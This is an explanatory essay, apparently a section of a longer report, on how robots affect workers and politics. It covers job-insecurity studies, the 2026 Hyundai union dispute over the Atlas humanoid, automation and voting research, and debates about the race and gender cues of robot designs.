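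Being replaced by another person hurts a worker's sense of her own worth more than being replaced by a robot, because she may ask what the other person has that she lacks. This is different from identity threat, which concerns humans as a group. Granulo and colleagues also found that people saw robots as the greater threat to their economic future, but the harm to self-worth consistently outweighed this worry. People can therefore find a robot easier to accept as a replacement and still be more afraid about their next job.

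Granulo and colleagues did not vary the robots' appearance, and some of their scenarios involved software. But together with the results of Wang and colleagues, their findings suggest that human-like design may take away part of what makes being replaced by a machine easier to bear, though neither team tested this directly. An assembly worker who loses her job to a fixed arm can tell herself that no person could match its speed. She may find that harder if a robot with two hands stands at her bench and uses her tools.

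A robot's apparent gender or race could have a similar effect, since people compare themselves most with those who resemble them. For example, a female receptionist might feel more replaceable if the robot receptionist also seemed female. The experiments on racialised and gendered robots described earlier can't confirm this, because their participants' jobs weren't at risk.

### Insecurity around ordinary robots

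Robots can make workers feel insecure about their jobs even when they don't look human. In *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (2023), Yam, Tang and colleagues compared 185 metropolitan areas in the United States, using data on industrial robots from 2010 to 2015. Areas with more robots per worker had more online searches for recruitment sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed. The relationship was weak, and robot density and unemployment together accounted for about 5% of the variation in searches.

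People also search for jobs because they want better ones, so searches are an imperfect measure of insecurity. Areas with many robots also differ from other areas in more than their robots. South Bend, Indiana, which had 19.5 robots per 1,000 workers, has very different industries from Anchorage, Alaska, which had 0.1. Robot density was not associated with unemployment, so if the searches reflect insecurity, people felt it even where robots had not visibly reduced employment.

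An experiment in Singapore provides better evidence of cause and effect. Yam and colleagues randomly assigned 343 working parents of university students to read one of three articles. Those who read about robots in business rated their job insecurity at 3.64 on average on a five-point scale. Those who read about advanced robots in an article that didn't mention work averaged 3.12, as did those who read an article unrelated to robots. When participants then chose which of five online services interested them most, 36 people in the first group picked career services, compared with 19 in each of the other groups.

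Reading about impressive robots made participants feel insecure only when the robots were doing business tasks. This fits the finding that people felt more threatened by an android when they heard that robots could outperform humans. It also suggests that a humanoid dancing in a shopping centre may worry people less about their jobs than a news report showing a plain robotic arm in a warehouse.

Yam and colleagues also followed 118 engineers at an Indian car manufacturer for ten working days. On days when the engineers reported that robots did or helped with more of their work, they felt less secure in their jobs. When they felt less secure, they reported more burnout and more rudeness towards colleagues.

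However, the engineers reported less burnout and less rudeness on days with more robot use, even after the researchers allowed for job insecurity. Robot use was associated with a 0.04-point increase in burnout through job insecurity, and a 0.12-point decrease apart from it. The robots may have taken over tiring tasks while also making the engineers worry about the future, although daily questionnaires can't establish that the robots caused either change.

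Working beside a human-like robot could have similarly mixed effects. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Allison Sauppé and Bilge Mutlu in which workers who worked alongside a robot with some human-like features viewed it more favourably. Workers can like a robot and still fear what the company will do with it, so an employer who asks staff only whether they like their new humanoid could miss their worries about their jobs.

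## Robots in labour disputes and elections

Automation backlash is organised or political resistance to automation. In the cases that journalists and researchers have documented, people mostly fought over jobs, pay and control of the workplace, and machines with no human features were enough to set them off. Backlash takes several forms:

- Bargaining: a union asks for contract terms such as a job guarantee, a share of the savings or a right to approve new machines.
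- Strikes: workers stop work to press such demands. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers walked out for three days, partly over automated cranes and gates.
- Voting: people who have lost out to automation, or expect to, support parties that promise radical change.
- Demands for law: California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks. The governor vetoed both.
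- Damage to machines: in the 1810s, the English textile workers known as Luddites smashed knitting frames and looms. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of attack "collective bargaining by riot", because many machine-breakers wanted better terms from their employers and had no objection to machinery as such.

Unions write down their demands, so it is fairly easy to find out whether they object to a robot's appearance. Voters and vandals seldom explain their actions, so their motives are harder to establish.

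### The Hyundai dispute of 2026

In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group showed Atlas, the humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas. The group planned to have Atlas sort parts at its electric-vehicle plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. The group's vice chairman, Jang Jaehoon, said robots would do dangerous and repetitive jobs and create new types of work.

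The Hyundai branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union answered on 22 January that "without labor-management agreement, not a single robot can enter the workplace" (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). The union argued that three workers on 100 million won a year cost an employer 300 million won annually, while a robot costs only its maintenance once the company has bought it. Analysts put the price of an Atlas at about 200 million won ($130,000), or two years' pay for one such worker.

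*Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that by the time wage talks opened in May, the union had added a demand for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". Its more familiar demands were higher base pay, a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit, and retirement at 65 instead of 60. The union also wanted to replace hourly wages with salaries so that members would not lose income if automation cut their hours.

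On 24 June, the union's members voted to authorise a strike. The 34,371 votes in favour came from 92.03% of those who voted and 86.65% of all 39,668 members (양, 2026, *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%*). News reports used both figures, but *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) mistakenly applies the 92% to the whole membership.

The vote is weak evidence of anger about robots. According to 이데일리's *현대차 노조, 파업 투표 92% 찬성…전년비 1.1%p 높아* (2026), 90.93% of voters had backed a strike the year before, when Hyundai had not yet announced its plan for Atlas. Members of this union authorise strikes by large majorities whether or not humanoid robots are on the agenda. The headline of 최's report on the June vote, *현대차 노조, 파업 투표 가결…'순이익 30% 성과급', '신규 충원'* (2026), mentioned bonuses and new hiring but not robots.

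The partial strikes began on 13 July, when each of the two daily shifts left two hours early. humanoid.guide's *Hyundai workers seek consent rights on Atlas deployment* reports that the union later extended the stoppages to four hours per shift. On 21 August, it held its first full-day strike in ten years. By the end, each worker had struck for 60 hours, and the production lines had lost 120 hours over the two shifts. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry estimates of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales.

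Negotiators reached a deal on 25 August, and members ratified it on 31 August with 61.55% of the vote. The table compares what the union asked for with what it got, using the terms in 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) and the company's announcement.

| Issue | Demand | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |
| Bonus | 30% of the previous year's net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
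| Retirement age | 65 | 65 if the law changes |
| Robots and AI | Job guarantees, and no robots without the union's agreement | Information about new projects, and a joint response to changes in the industry |

Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers, 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), which is openly hostile to the union's leaders, points out that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in a decade. It also complains that the promises lie in the future, which is a fair objection and applies to robots too. A right to information is much weaker than a right to refuse, and the reported terms include neither a veto over Atlas nor a guarantee that nobody will lose a job to it.

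The deal therefore ended the 2026 wage talks without settling whether Atlas can work in Korean factories. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) lists job security in the face of robotics among the issues the company still has to address.

### Was it a strike about robots?

Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, presented the July walkout as opposition to the Atlas robot. Hyundai denied this a week later, saying the union's demands were about wages, bonuses and retirement (Ars Technica, *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks*, 2026).

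Neither account fits all the facts. *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the union had made a demand about AI and employment, and that one of its main negotiators, Byun Jun-hwan, told The Wall Street Journal that "we have to prepare to ensure there are safeguards in place". Hyundai denied only that the talks covered the possible use of robots at its Korean plants, so the union could still have been asking for job guarantees in case robots arrived. When Hyundai announced the August deal, it also said the two sides had agreed that robotics was essential to the company's survival, so the subject had come up.

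Pay seems to have mattered more, however. 헤럴드경제 미주판 lists base pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the points that held up the talks. Samsung had just agreed to bonuses that Pearl puts at almost $400,000 per worker at its memory-chip plant, which gave carworkers a good reason to hold out for more money that year. The union had also held partial strikes the year before, when Atlas was not an issue.

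Some demands concerned both pay and automation. Later retirement would raise members' lifetime earnings, and it would also make it harder for Hyundai to shrink its workforce by not replacing people who retire. A salary would protect workers' income if their hours were cut, whether because of robots or for another reason. Because of this overlap, it is impossible to say what share of the strike was about robots.

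### Jobs, control and the shape of Atlas

The union's published arguments against Atlas don't depend on its appearance. A two-armed machine on wheels would also cost its owner little after purchase. In its January warning, the union refused to let in any robot "with new technology" without an agreement, whether or not it was humanoid (translated by Darth Sahara, 2026, in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). It never complained that Atlas was eerie or made people feel less special. Of the two kinds of threat that psychologists measure in the laboratory, to resources and to identity, the union raised only the threat to resources.

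Costs alone may not explain why the union opposed a humanoid robot in particular. South Korean factories already have more industrial robots per worker than those of any other country, and robot arms have welded Hyundai's cars for decades.

Humanoid robots most likely alarm workers because their shape affects which jobs they might do. A welding arm is bolted in place and repeats one operation, so workers can see which jobs are at risk. Atlas is supposed to walk up to workstations built for people and, by about 2030, to take on complex assembly. If that works, few jobs on the line are obviously safe. On this explanation, the human form matters as a sign of versatility, and a less human-looking machine with the same abilities should cause the same alarm. The American dockworkers fit this explanation, since they struck over cranes and gates that don't look human.

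Written statements can't rule out that Atlas's appearance also mattered. A union drafts its demands to win a contract, and "it frightens us" is a weak bargaining position. Some members may have disliked Atlas for reasons they didn't tell a negotiator. A survey asking Hyundai workers how they would feel about the same deployment with a different machine would be cheap and informative, but nobody appears to have done one.

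Atlas's appearance probably had more influence on the news coverage. Bonuses and retirement ages are hard to photograph, and a strike against humanoid robots is more newsworthy than one over 149,600 won a month. The Next Web illustrated its report on the vote with a picture from EngineAI, a different robot maker. Hyundai had helped to make Atlas famous. On 6 July, a week before the walkouts, Hyundai Motor (2026) announced that it had brought the robot into a live football World Cup match.

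The dispute could set a pattern for other Korean employers. Under a labour law that took effect in 2026, unions can bargain over company decisions that would substantially change working conditions. A plan to bring in robots might qualify, regardless of their shape.

### The United Auto Workers and the march in Poland

In the United States, the United Auto Workers (UAW) has so far focused on who gets the money from robots. Its president, Shawn Fain, told the union's convention in Detroit in June 2026 that AI and robotics were a growing threat to manufacturing jobs. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* reports that he was less concerned about the technology than about who benefits from it. The union wants workers to share in productivity gains, and guarantees that new technology won't simply mean fewer jobs. In its 2023 strike, it asked for a 32-hour week at full pay,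 a traditional way of sharing such gains, but did not get it.

The roughly 50 collaborative robots, or "cobots", that work alongside staff at General Motors' Factory ZERO in Detroit look nothing like people. Cobots are usually arms with sensors and force limits that let them operate without a cage. GM had recently laid off more than 1,000 workers at the plant. The layoffs were connected with electric-vehicle production, and 50 arms could hardly have replaced 1,000 people. But a worker who sees the arms arrive as her colleagues leave might well think the two are connected, and a union can use that belief whether or not it is right.

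In early September 2026, activists in Poland staged a protest with about 30 humanoid and four-legged robots outside the country's digital affairs ministry. The robots stood with placards while loudspeakers played chants such as "We want regulations, we want rules, we want law". TechSpot's *In a bizarre twist, robots protest in Poland* (2026) notes that people had positioned the robots by hand and that the robots did not move much. Democratism, a group that wants a public debate about how AI and robots affect work, organised the protest.

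The group's spokesman, Grzegorz Kuliś, was worried about software replacing people in "cognitive work" as well as about humanoids. The 30 robots outside a ministry attracted international coverage that a petition probably would not have. The march shows how campaigners can use a robot's body to draw attention to automation, including software that has no body of its own. It provides no evidence that the robots changed anyone's opinion, or that people would have ignored a crowd of human protesters.

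### Attacks on robots and driverless cars

Driverless cars are the machines that people attack most visibly today. In December 2018, Simon Romero reported in The New York Times that people in Chandler, Arizona, had attacked driverless vans owned by Waymo, Google's sister company, at least 21 times in two years. They had thrown rocks, slashed a tyre and, in one case, pointed a gun at the person behind the wheel. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned a Waymo car in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several in June 2025.

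People have attacked Waymo's cars, which have no face or limbs, so an autonomous machine doesn't have to look human to be attacked. The number of attacks on cars and humanoids can't show which people would rather attack unless it is adjusted for the hours each kind of machine spends among strangers. Waymo's cars drive on public streets all day, often with nobody inside, while most humanoids work in factories or perform with a minder watching.

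Not every attack should be counted as a backlash against automation. Some residents of Chandler objected to the company testing cars on roads where their children played, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in nearby Tempe earlier that year. The Los Angeles fires took place during protests against immigration raids. In 2015, vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot with a bucket for a torso and foam arms that was hitchhiking across the country. It wasn't doing work that people were paid to do, and its makers never learned the motive.

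By contrast, the Hyundai union damaged nothing, even though it had a clear grievance about robots. Workers who can legally stop production have less need to damage machines. If that is right, attacks on them should be more common among people who have no union, no vote on the matter and nobody to complain to, such as most people who share a street with driverless cars.

### Industrial robots and elections

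The most systematic evidence concerns voting. In *Political machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen asked whether robots had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 American presidential election. They compared local labour markets with different levels of exposure to industrial robots.

In studies like this, researchers estimate each area's exposure to robots from its industries. They multiply the number of robots each industry added per 1,000 workers nationwide by that industry's share of local employment, then add up the results for all industries. Suppose carmakers added 20 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry added any. An area where carmakers employ 10% of workers would have an exposure of 2 robots per 1,000 (0.10 × 20), and an area with no car plants would have an exposure of zero.

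Support for Trump was significantly higher in areas with more exposure to robots, even after Frey and colleagues accounted for other explanations such as offshoring and competition from imports. They estimated that if exposure had not risen in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and become president.

The election was so close that a small effect on votes could have changed the outcome. Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, and all three by fewer than 80,000 votes in total. In any of them, a switch by about four in every thousand voters would have reversed the result. Many other factors could have moved that many votes, so robots decided the election at most in the sense that those factors did too.

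Area-level studies also can't show who changed their vote. The extra Trump supporters in a car-making town might have been displaced workers, shopkeepers worried about the town's decline, or people who had never worked in a factory.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig tackled this problem in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), which covers 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not simply ask people about their current jobs. A man who lost his place on an assembly line and now drives a delivery van would seem to have little exposure to industrial robots, though robots had changed his life. So they estimated each person's exposure in three steps:

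1. They predicted which occupations a person with those characteristics would probably have had in the labour market as it was before the robots came.
2. They weighted each occupation by how easily machines could do it.
3. They multiplied the result by how quickly the person's country was adopting robots at the time.

People more exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. The link remained when Anelli and colleagues adjusted for nativism, worries about status, traditional values and globalisation, though automation also seemed to interact with some of those attitudes. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of towns, but it doesn't come from an experiment. The predicted occupations depend on factors such as education, which influence voting in many other ways, and statistical adjustment can't be guaranteed to remove all those other influences.

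The robots in both studies were industrial robots, which during those years were mostly arms that welded, painted or lifted behind safety fences. Few voters are likely to have seen one at work, and the robots did not look like people. Their effect on politics presumably came through wages, lost jobs and the local economy. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers in the United States lowered wages by about 0.4% and the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points. Robots can therefore provoke a political reaction without looking human. No election study has had enough humanoids to test whether a human-like body would make that reaction stronger.

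### Misplaced blame

Automation can change the result of an election even when hardly anybody mentions robots, because voters who lose work to machines may blame something else. Trump campaigned in 2016 on trade and immigration, and Europe's radical-right parties have also built their appeal mainly on immigration. Someone who loses work to a machine and votes for such a candidate or party may sincerely believe that foreigners took the job.

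Nicole Wu found signs of this in *Misattributed blame?* (2022), using a 2016 national survey of American voters. Workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and favour restrictions on immigration, even after she controlled for the usual explanations of those views. In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that people who were more worried about automation also tended to be more hostile to immigrants.

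Worry about robots could cause that hostility, because a person who expects jobs to become scarce may see other job seekers as rivals. But some people are more inclined to feel threatened by any change, and they would report more worry and more hostility even if neither caused the other.

Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray found nearly the opposite in *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* (2020), a set of six studies with 3,312 participants. In the first study, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about other human groups. In later studies, participants who were reminded of the growing robot workforce expressed less prejudice, were more willing to accept people from other groups as leaders or relatives, and distributed wages more equally in a simulated economy. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to "panhumanism", a sense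 that all humans belong to one group, which robots bring to mind because they are outside it.

Both findings could be true if people respond differently to robots in general than to a specific threat to their own job. A packer who reads a magazine article about machines that will one day do everyone's work might feel that her Romanian colleague is very much like her, compared with a robot. If her employer then announces that new machines will halve the packing team, she and her colleague will be competing for the remaining jobs, and their similarities won't help either of them keep one. Jackson and colleagues expect that automation will sometimes worsen tensions between groups and sometimes ease them.

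No one has directly tested this explanation. A suitable experiment would remind all participants of robot workers and vary only whether their own jobs were at stake. Experimenters could also vary how human the robots looked. A lifelike android might make the boundary between humans and machines seem more important, or it might blur that boundary and weaken the sense that all humans are one group.

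Organisations can also influence whom people blame. The Hyundai union told its members that their problem was "capitalists seeking to maximize profit", and they directed their strike at management. In Poland, Kuliś instead tried to redirect attention from migrants to machines. He said people were arguing about migrants while "the vast majority of 'migrants'" would arrive as AI agents over undersea cables or as humanoids in containers from China. But the comparison also uses the language of hostility to immigrants, and may make some listeners more hostile to them.

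### How companies describe automation

Companies know that how they describe robots could affect how people react. In October 2025, Karen Weise of The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents about a plan to automate much of its warehouse work. Amazon's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives had told the board that robots could let the company avoid adding more than 600,000 jobs by 2033 while selling twice as many products.

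The documents also discussed how to present this, including avoiding the words "automation" and "AI", using phrases such as "advanced technology" instead, and replacing "robot" with "cobot". They suggested that Amazon improve its image as a "good corporate citizen" by joining local events such as parades. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one team. It denied telling executives to avoid particular words, and said it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season.

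"Cobot" is an engineering term, and it suits an arm that hands parts to the person beside it. As a general replacement for "robot", it would be misleading, because a machine that lets Amazon leave a job unfilled works in place of a person rather than with one. Hyundai's preferred description, that robots will do dangerous and repetitive tasks, is more informative, but it omits that many factory jobs are repetitive and that people are paid to do them.

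It is unclear whether such language works. In the supervision experiments described earlier, introducing an industrial arm as a colleague with a name did not increase trust in it. People with jobs to lose, unlike those participants, may be harder to persuade. The Hyundai union knew of Jang's assurances about dangerous work when it issued its warning two weeks later. Friendly language may do more to delay a reaction among people who haven't yet thought about automation, such as residents of a town where a company plans to build a warehouse.

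Employers' choice of words can also distort the evidence on job losses from automation, because researchers often have to rely on the causes employers report. A company that uses the term "advanced technology" will be harder to find in the data. So will one that uses machines from the start instead of hiring people, because it eliminates no existing jobs.

### Does a body make job losses visible?

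Even if backlash against automation doesn't require human-like robots, they might intensify it, because a humanoid at a workbench is a more visible replacement for a worker than software is. If so, people should react more strongly to humanoids than to other automation that eliminates as many jobs.

Office work is a useful test because AI has been replacing some of it without robots. Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. According to the bank, AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. The count depends on employers' explanations, and some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

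These figures show that people can notice job losses even when the technology causing them has no physical form. They can learn about them from an employer's announcement, a news report or a colleague's farewell email. Such losses can also lead to organised resistance. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, a technology they had encountered only as text on a screen.

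The Hyundai dispute also arose before any Atlas had started work in Korea, and the company had set no date for one to do so. Workers in Ulsan were responding to an announcement and a cost calculation, much as the screenwriters had responded to what a chatbot might soon do to their trade. Film of Atlas may have made the prospect seem more real, but a credible company memo might have had the same effect.

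Appearance may still have a smaller effect. Nobody has compared reactions to the same number of layoffs when the replacement is a humanoid, a robot arm or a program. The affected workers also differ, since carworkers have a strong union and a tradition of striking, while many graphic designers work alone. If humanoids arrive first in heavily unionised factories, they will seem to provoke more resistance than software does, even if their appearance has nothing to do with it.

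## How should a robot look? The arguments and the rules

Makers have to choose a robot's colour, shape and face long before researchers know how those choices affect people. Some of the choices also raise ethical questions that experiments on trust can't answer, such as whether it is wrong to sell a mechanical servant that seems to belong to a particular race. Makers get little guidance from the law, because current rules cover how robots behave far more than how they look.

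### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow (2019), in *Robotics has a race problem*, argues that someone who designs a humanoid robot has no innocent choice of colour. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2018 shooting study, capitalises "White" when he means the race and not the colour. His argument has four premises:

1. People assign races to humanoid robots, and they are likely to see a robot with a white surface as White.
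2. Most humanoids have white surfaces. If nearly all of them seem White, their makers are treating White people as the standard human beings, which invites a charge of racism.
3. Robots serve people and do as they are told. A humanoid that seems Black, Brown or Asian therefore depicts people of that race as servants or slaves.
4. A humanoid has to seem to be of one race or another.

If all four are true, white robots and dark robots are each open to a different objection. Sparrow hopes the fourth is false, and that designers can build social robots that people don't assign a race to.

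The third premise draws on the history of robots in fiction. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour, and Karel Čapek introduced it in his play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and first staged in January 1921. In the play, a company makes artificial workers out of organic matter, and they eventually revolt. Čapek's robots weren't dark-skinned, and in *Do robots have race* Sparrow accepts that Čapek was arguably more concerned with class than with the slave trade. But the association with slavery grew stronger once Americans took up robotics. Sparrow cites the scholar Louis Chude-Sokei, who found that debates about whether robots could be sentient closely resemble earlier debates about whether Africans had souls.

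In 1930, the American company Westinghouse made the association explicit when it built "Rastus", a robot with black rubber skin and a sharecropper's cotton overalls, and exhibited it around the country. Its act included having an apple shot off its head. Simone Browne, another scholar Sparrow cites, argues that Rastus reassured White factory workers that they would keep their racial privilege even if robots threatened their jobs.

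Sparrow thinks robots also got their white shells from science fiction. For most of the 20th century, American and European writers and film-makers imagined a clean white and silver future with White people living in it. Engineers who grew up on those stories then built the machines they had seen in them. Sparrow concludes that modern robots have "White bodies but servile" souls, and leaves researchers to find out which of the two associations affects people more.

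### Do the premises hold?

Sparrow has good evidence that most humanoids were white when he wrote. He looked at the 125 robots in the ABOT database that scored at least 25 out of 100 for human-likeness. Of these, 61 were entirely white, 21 were white with a little of another colour, and 8 were mostly white. Another 16 were silver, and only 3 were mainly black or brown. That makes 66% of them white, or 72% if the mostly white robots are included.

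It is less clear that people see these white robots as White. The experiments in which people named a robot's race mostly used human skin tones, not factory white. Sparrow replies that nobody's skin is literally white, and that Whiteness is a social status associated with purity and self-reliance, so a glossy white shell may suggest Whiteness even better than a realistic skin tone. This is an interpretation of European and American culture, and few researchers have tested it on people looking at actual robots.

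Christoph Bartneck, who led the shooting study, warned in Scientific American against "sensationalism" and added that "not everything is about race". One objection is that white washing machines have no race, so white robots may not have one either. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, Sparrow answered that race is a social relationship, and that machines have a race if people treat them as though they do. His standard for this is that most people who encounter a robot respond to it in racial terms. The evidence that they do is weak, apart from people's willingness to name a robot's race.

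The second and third premises also depend on different ideas of what a robot represents. The objection to nearly all robots seeming White presumably assumes that robots appear in roles people respect, as teachers or doctors do on television. The objection to robots seeming Black assumes that they do menial work on command. A particular machine can fit either assumption, but it is harder for it to fit both. A White-looking robot that scrubs toilets doesn't deprive anyone of a flattering portrayal, and a Black-looking robot that teaches physics hardly resembles a slave. The dilemma is therefore most serious for makers of general-purpose humanoids, who can't know what work their robots will do.

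The third premise also needs an account of the harm. Sparrow suggests that representing people as slaves might make us more inclined to treat them that way, or might be disrespectful whatever its effects, but he doesn't argue for either claim at length. Researchers could test the first claim by having people give orders to robots of different colours for several weeks, and then measuring how they treat human workers. The second can't be tested this way, and people who reject it will probably say that a robot is a tool, even if it has a human shape.

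### "The Whiteness of AI"

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, both then at Cambridge, make a broader case that covers chatbots, stock pictures and films as well as robots. They point out that films nearly always give intelligent machines White actors or voices, from the Terminator to HAL 9000. They also searched Google for pictures of "artificial intelligence". Many results were abstract, but all the human hands and humanoid robots in the others were white.

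They offer three explanations:

- White designers and film-makers think of White people as the default, so they make White machines without noticing.
- Their culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people, so a machine with those attributes seems White.
- A White machine that does all the unpleasant work allows White people to imagine a life of leisure with no people of colour in it, even as servants.

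Cave and Dihal think the first explanation is insufficient, because the same industries have often given aliens non-White features. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an alien based on an East Asian stereotype. This is a good argument that film-makers don't make every humanlike being White by default. It doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, and neither of them explains why a maker of home robots would choose white, the colour of most kitchen appliances.

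*The White of the AI* (2021), an opinion piece in Quillette, objected that the essence of AI is "the automation of mathematics and logic". That may be true of the technology, but Cave and Dihal were writing about how people picture it. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, was more sympathetic to them and asked for closer attention to gender and to the different forms that whiteness takes.

Sparrow thinks people may see a robot as a servant, whatever its colour, while Cave and Dihal think a White-looking machine ranks above marginalised people. They speculate that this could worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, and that people might defer to such a machine over a colleague who isn't White. Nobody appears to have tested this. Even a humanoid body made little difference in the drone task, so any effect of colour there may well be small.

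### Tesla's black and white robot

People have argued more about the colours of Optimus than about those of any other humanoid. When Elon Musk announced it in August 2021, no robot existed, so a person in a bodysuit danced on stage. The suit was white from the shoulders down and black from the neck up, according to the University of Toronto (2022). Edward Jones-Imhotep, a historian of technology there, said the presentation "obviously evokes minstrelsy and blackface", the American shows in which White performers blackened their faces to mock Black people. He studies "Black androids", mechanical figures that inventors built from the mid-18th century onwards to act out racist stereotypes. Davi Ottenheimer, a digital ethics expert, also compared the dance to a minstrel show and saw in the robot the fantasy of a controllable Black servant.

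Sceptics have a simpler explanation for the black head, which is that it is a screen. Fortune (2021) reported that the screen would be "presenting useful information", and most phone and television screens are black when off. In *Tesla's Black-Face Robot*, a post on his blog flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer describes a man who told him that the face had to be black because a white display wouldn't work. Ottenheimer replied with black text on a white background and asked whether the man could read it. Ottenheimer was right that the screen didn't have to be black, but black glass is so common in electronics that Tesla's designers could easily have chosen it without thinking about race.

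Sparrow told Scientific American that he reads Optimus as white. He suspects Tesla avoided an all-white robot so it could defend the design. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia thinks too much attention to race is distorting how people see the robot's colours.

The critics have a stronger case about the 2021 event than about the robot. The event combined a black head, a loose-limbed dance and a promise of a machine that would do "dangerous, repetitive and boring tasks". A robot that sorts parts in a factory has the same colours without the dance. Scholars who have thought hard about race also disagree about whether Optimus looks Black or White, so its colours probably don't have one obvious racial meaning. Researchers could investigate this with a method Sparrow has proposed, asking people to describe a robot in their own words and seeing whether they mention race. They could show some people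 the current Optimus and others a version with a white head, and show half of each group the 2021 dance first.

### Other colours, other bodies and mixed fleets

A maker could avoid the dilemma by choosing a colour that no human has. This would cost little, and the popularity of silver and teal in the experiments by He and colleagues suggests that many customers want such a colour anyway.

Sparrow isn't sure that it would work. He thinks people may see silver robots as White and any other humanoid servant as Black or Brown, even a blue one. If he is right on both points, no colour would avoid the problem. But because his theory could be used to read a race into any colour, it needs evidence from people who haven't heard of it. If most people describe a teal robot without mentioning race, and treat it no differently from a silver one, a maker has good reason to think that teal avoids the problem.

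Another possibility is a less human body, such as an arm on a wheeled base. Sparrow expects this to work better than a change of colour, because people rarely assign races to machines that don't look human. It also has more drawbacks. The robot might not manage stairs, it couldn't use familiar gestures, and people in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments said they would trust a robot less around the house if it didn't have a human shape. Guy Hoffman, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell, points out in *Humanizing the machines* (Jones, 2026) that forklifts don't have legs, and for warehouse work these drawbacks may be negligible.

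A maker could also sell humanoids in a range of skin tones, but Sparrow warns that this isn't enough if the shoeshine robots are always Black and the teachers always White. Cave and Dihal (2021) argue in *Race and AI* that in fiction, White characters and machines can play almost any role, while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones.

Customers could produce this pattern without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose a maker sells 1,000 robots to building firms and 1,000 to hospitals, and the buyers choose colours as participants did in the study by He and colleagues. The building sites would get 190 dark robots and 88 light ones, and the hospitals 43 dark and 279 light. The buyers might be thinking only of dirt and hygiene, but patients and passers-by would still see dark robots carrying bricks and light ones caring for the sick. The maker could prevent this by assigning colours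 at random, though some customers would object to paying for a colour they hadn't chosen.

### Gender cues

Gender raises a similar problem. Sparrow, Horn and Eyssel (2023), in *Do Robots Have Sex?*, describe three approaches: using gender stereotypes where they help the user, reversing them to challenge sexist assumptions, or trying to build robots without a gender. They argue that the choice depends on the larger political question of whether a just society would recognise some differences of sex or gender, or wouldn't classify people by them at all. Even people who agree about the ideal can disagree about what to do in a society that is still sexist.

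1X tried to avoid gender in designing NEO. Dar Sleeper, who leads its designers, told Dezeen that people feel threatened if a robot's shoulders are too broad, while a strongly tapered waist makes it "a little too sexy". His team aimed for a neutral body that was, if anything, slightly cartoonish. But people may still see a neutral body as male, and a robot's job can also lead them to assign it a gender. Sparrow said in his Carnegie Council talk that people call a robot male if it holds a shovel and female if it holds a mop. NEO mainly does housework, so some owners may think of it as female even if its body looks neutral.

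Matching a robot to its user requires someone to decide which category the user belongs to. The evidence that adults benefit from a match in gender is mixed, and matching skin tone may not affect everyone in the same way. In a study by He and colleagues, White and Asian participants who chose a robot that matched their own skin tended to say that it made them feel calm or that they liked the colour. Black participants who did so more often said that it looked strong or useful. A clinic that matched robots to patients by skin tone to comfort them might therefore comfort only some of them.

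Reversing stereotypes would mean, for example, giving a repair robot a female voice and a nursing robot a male one. Sparrow and colleagues worry that if nursing robots are all female and surgical robots all male, people will expect the same of human nurses and surgeons. Reversing the roles might weaken that expectation, though no one has shown that meeting such a robot changes how people treat women. Seaborn (2024), in *Bots against Bias*, suggests that robots could also help people notice their own biases. Makers have little commercial reason to try, because they could lose sales if customers thought a robot unsuited to its job, while any benefit would go to society at large.

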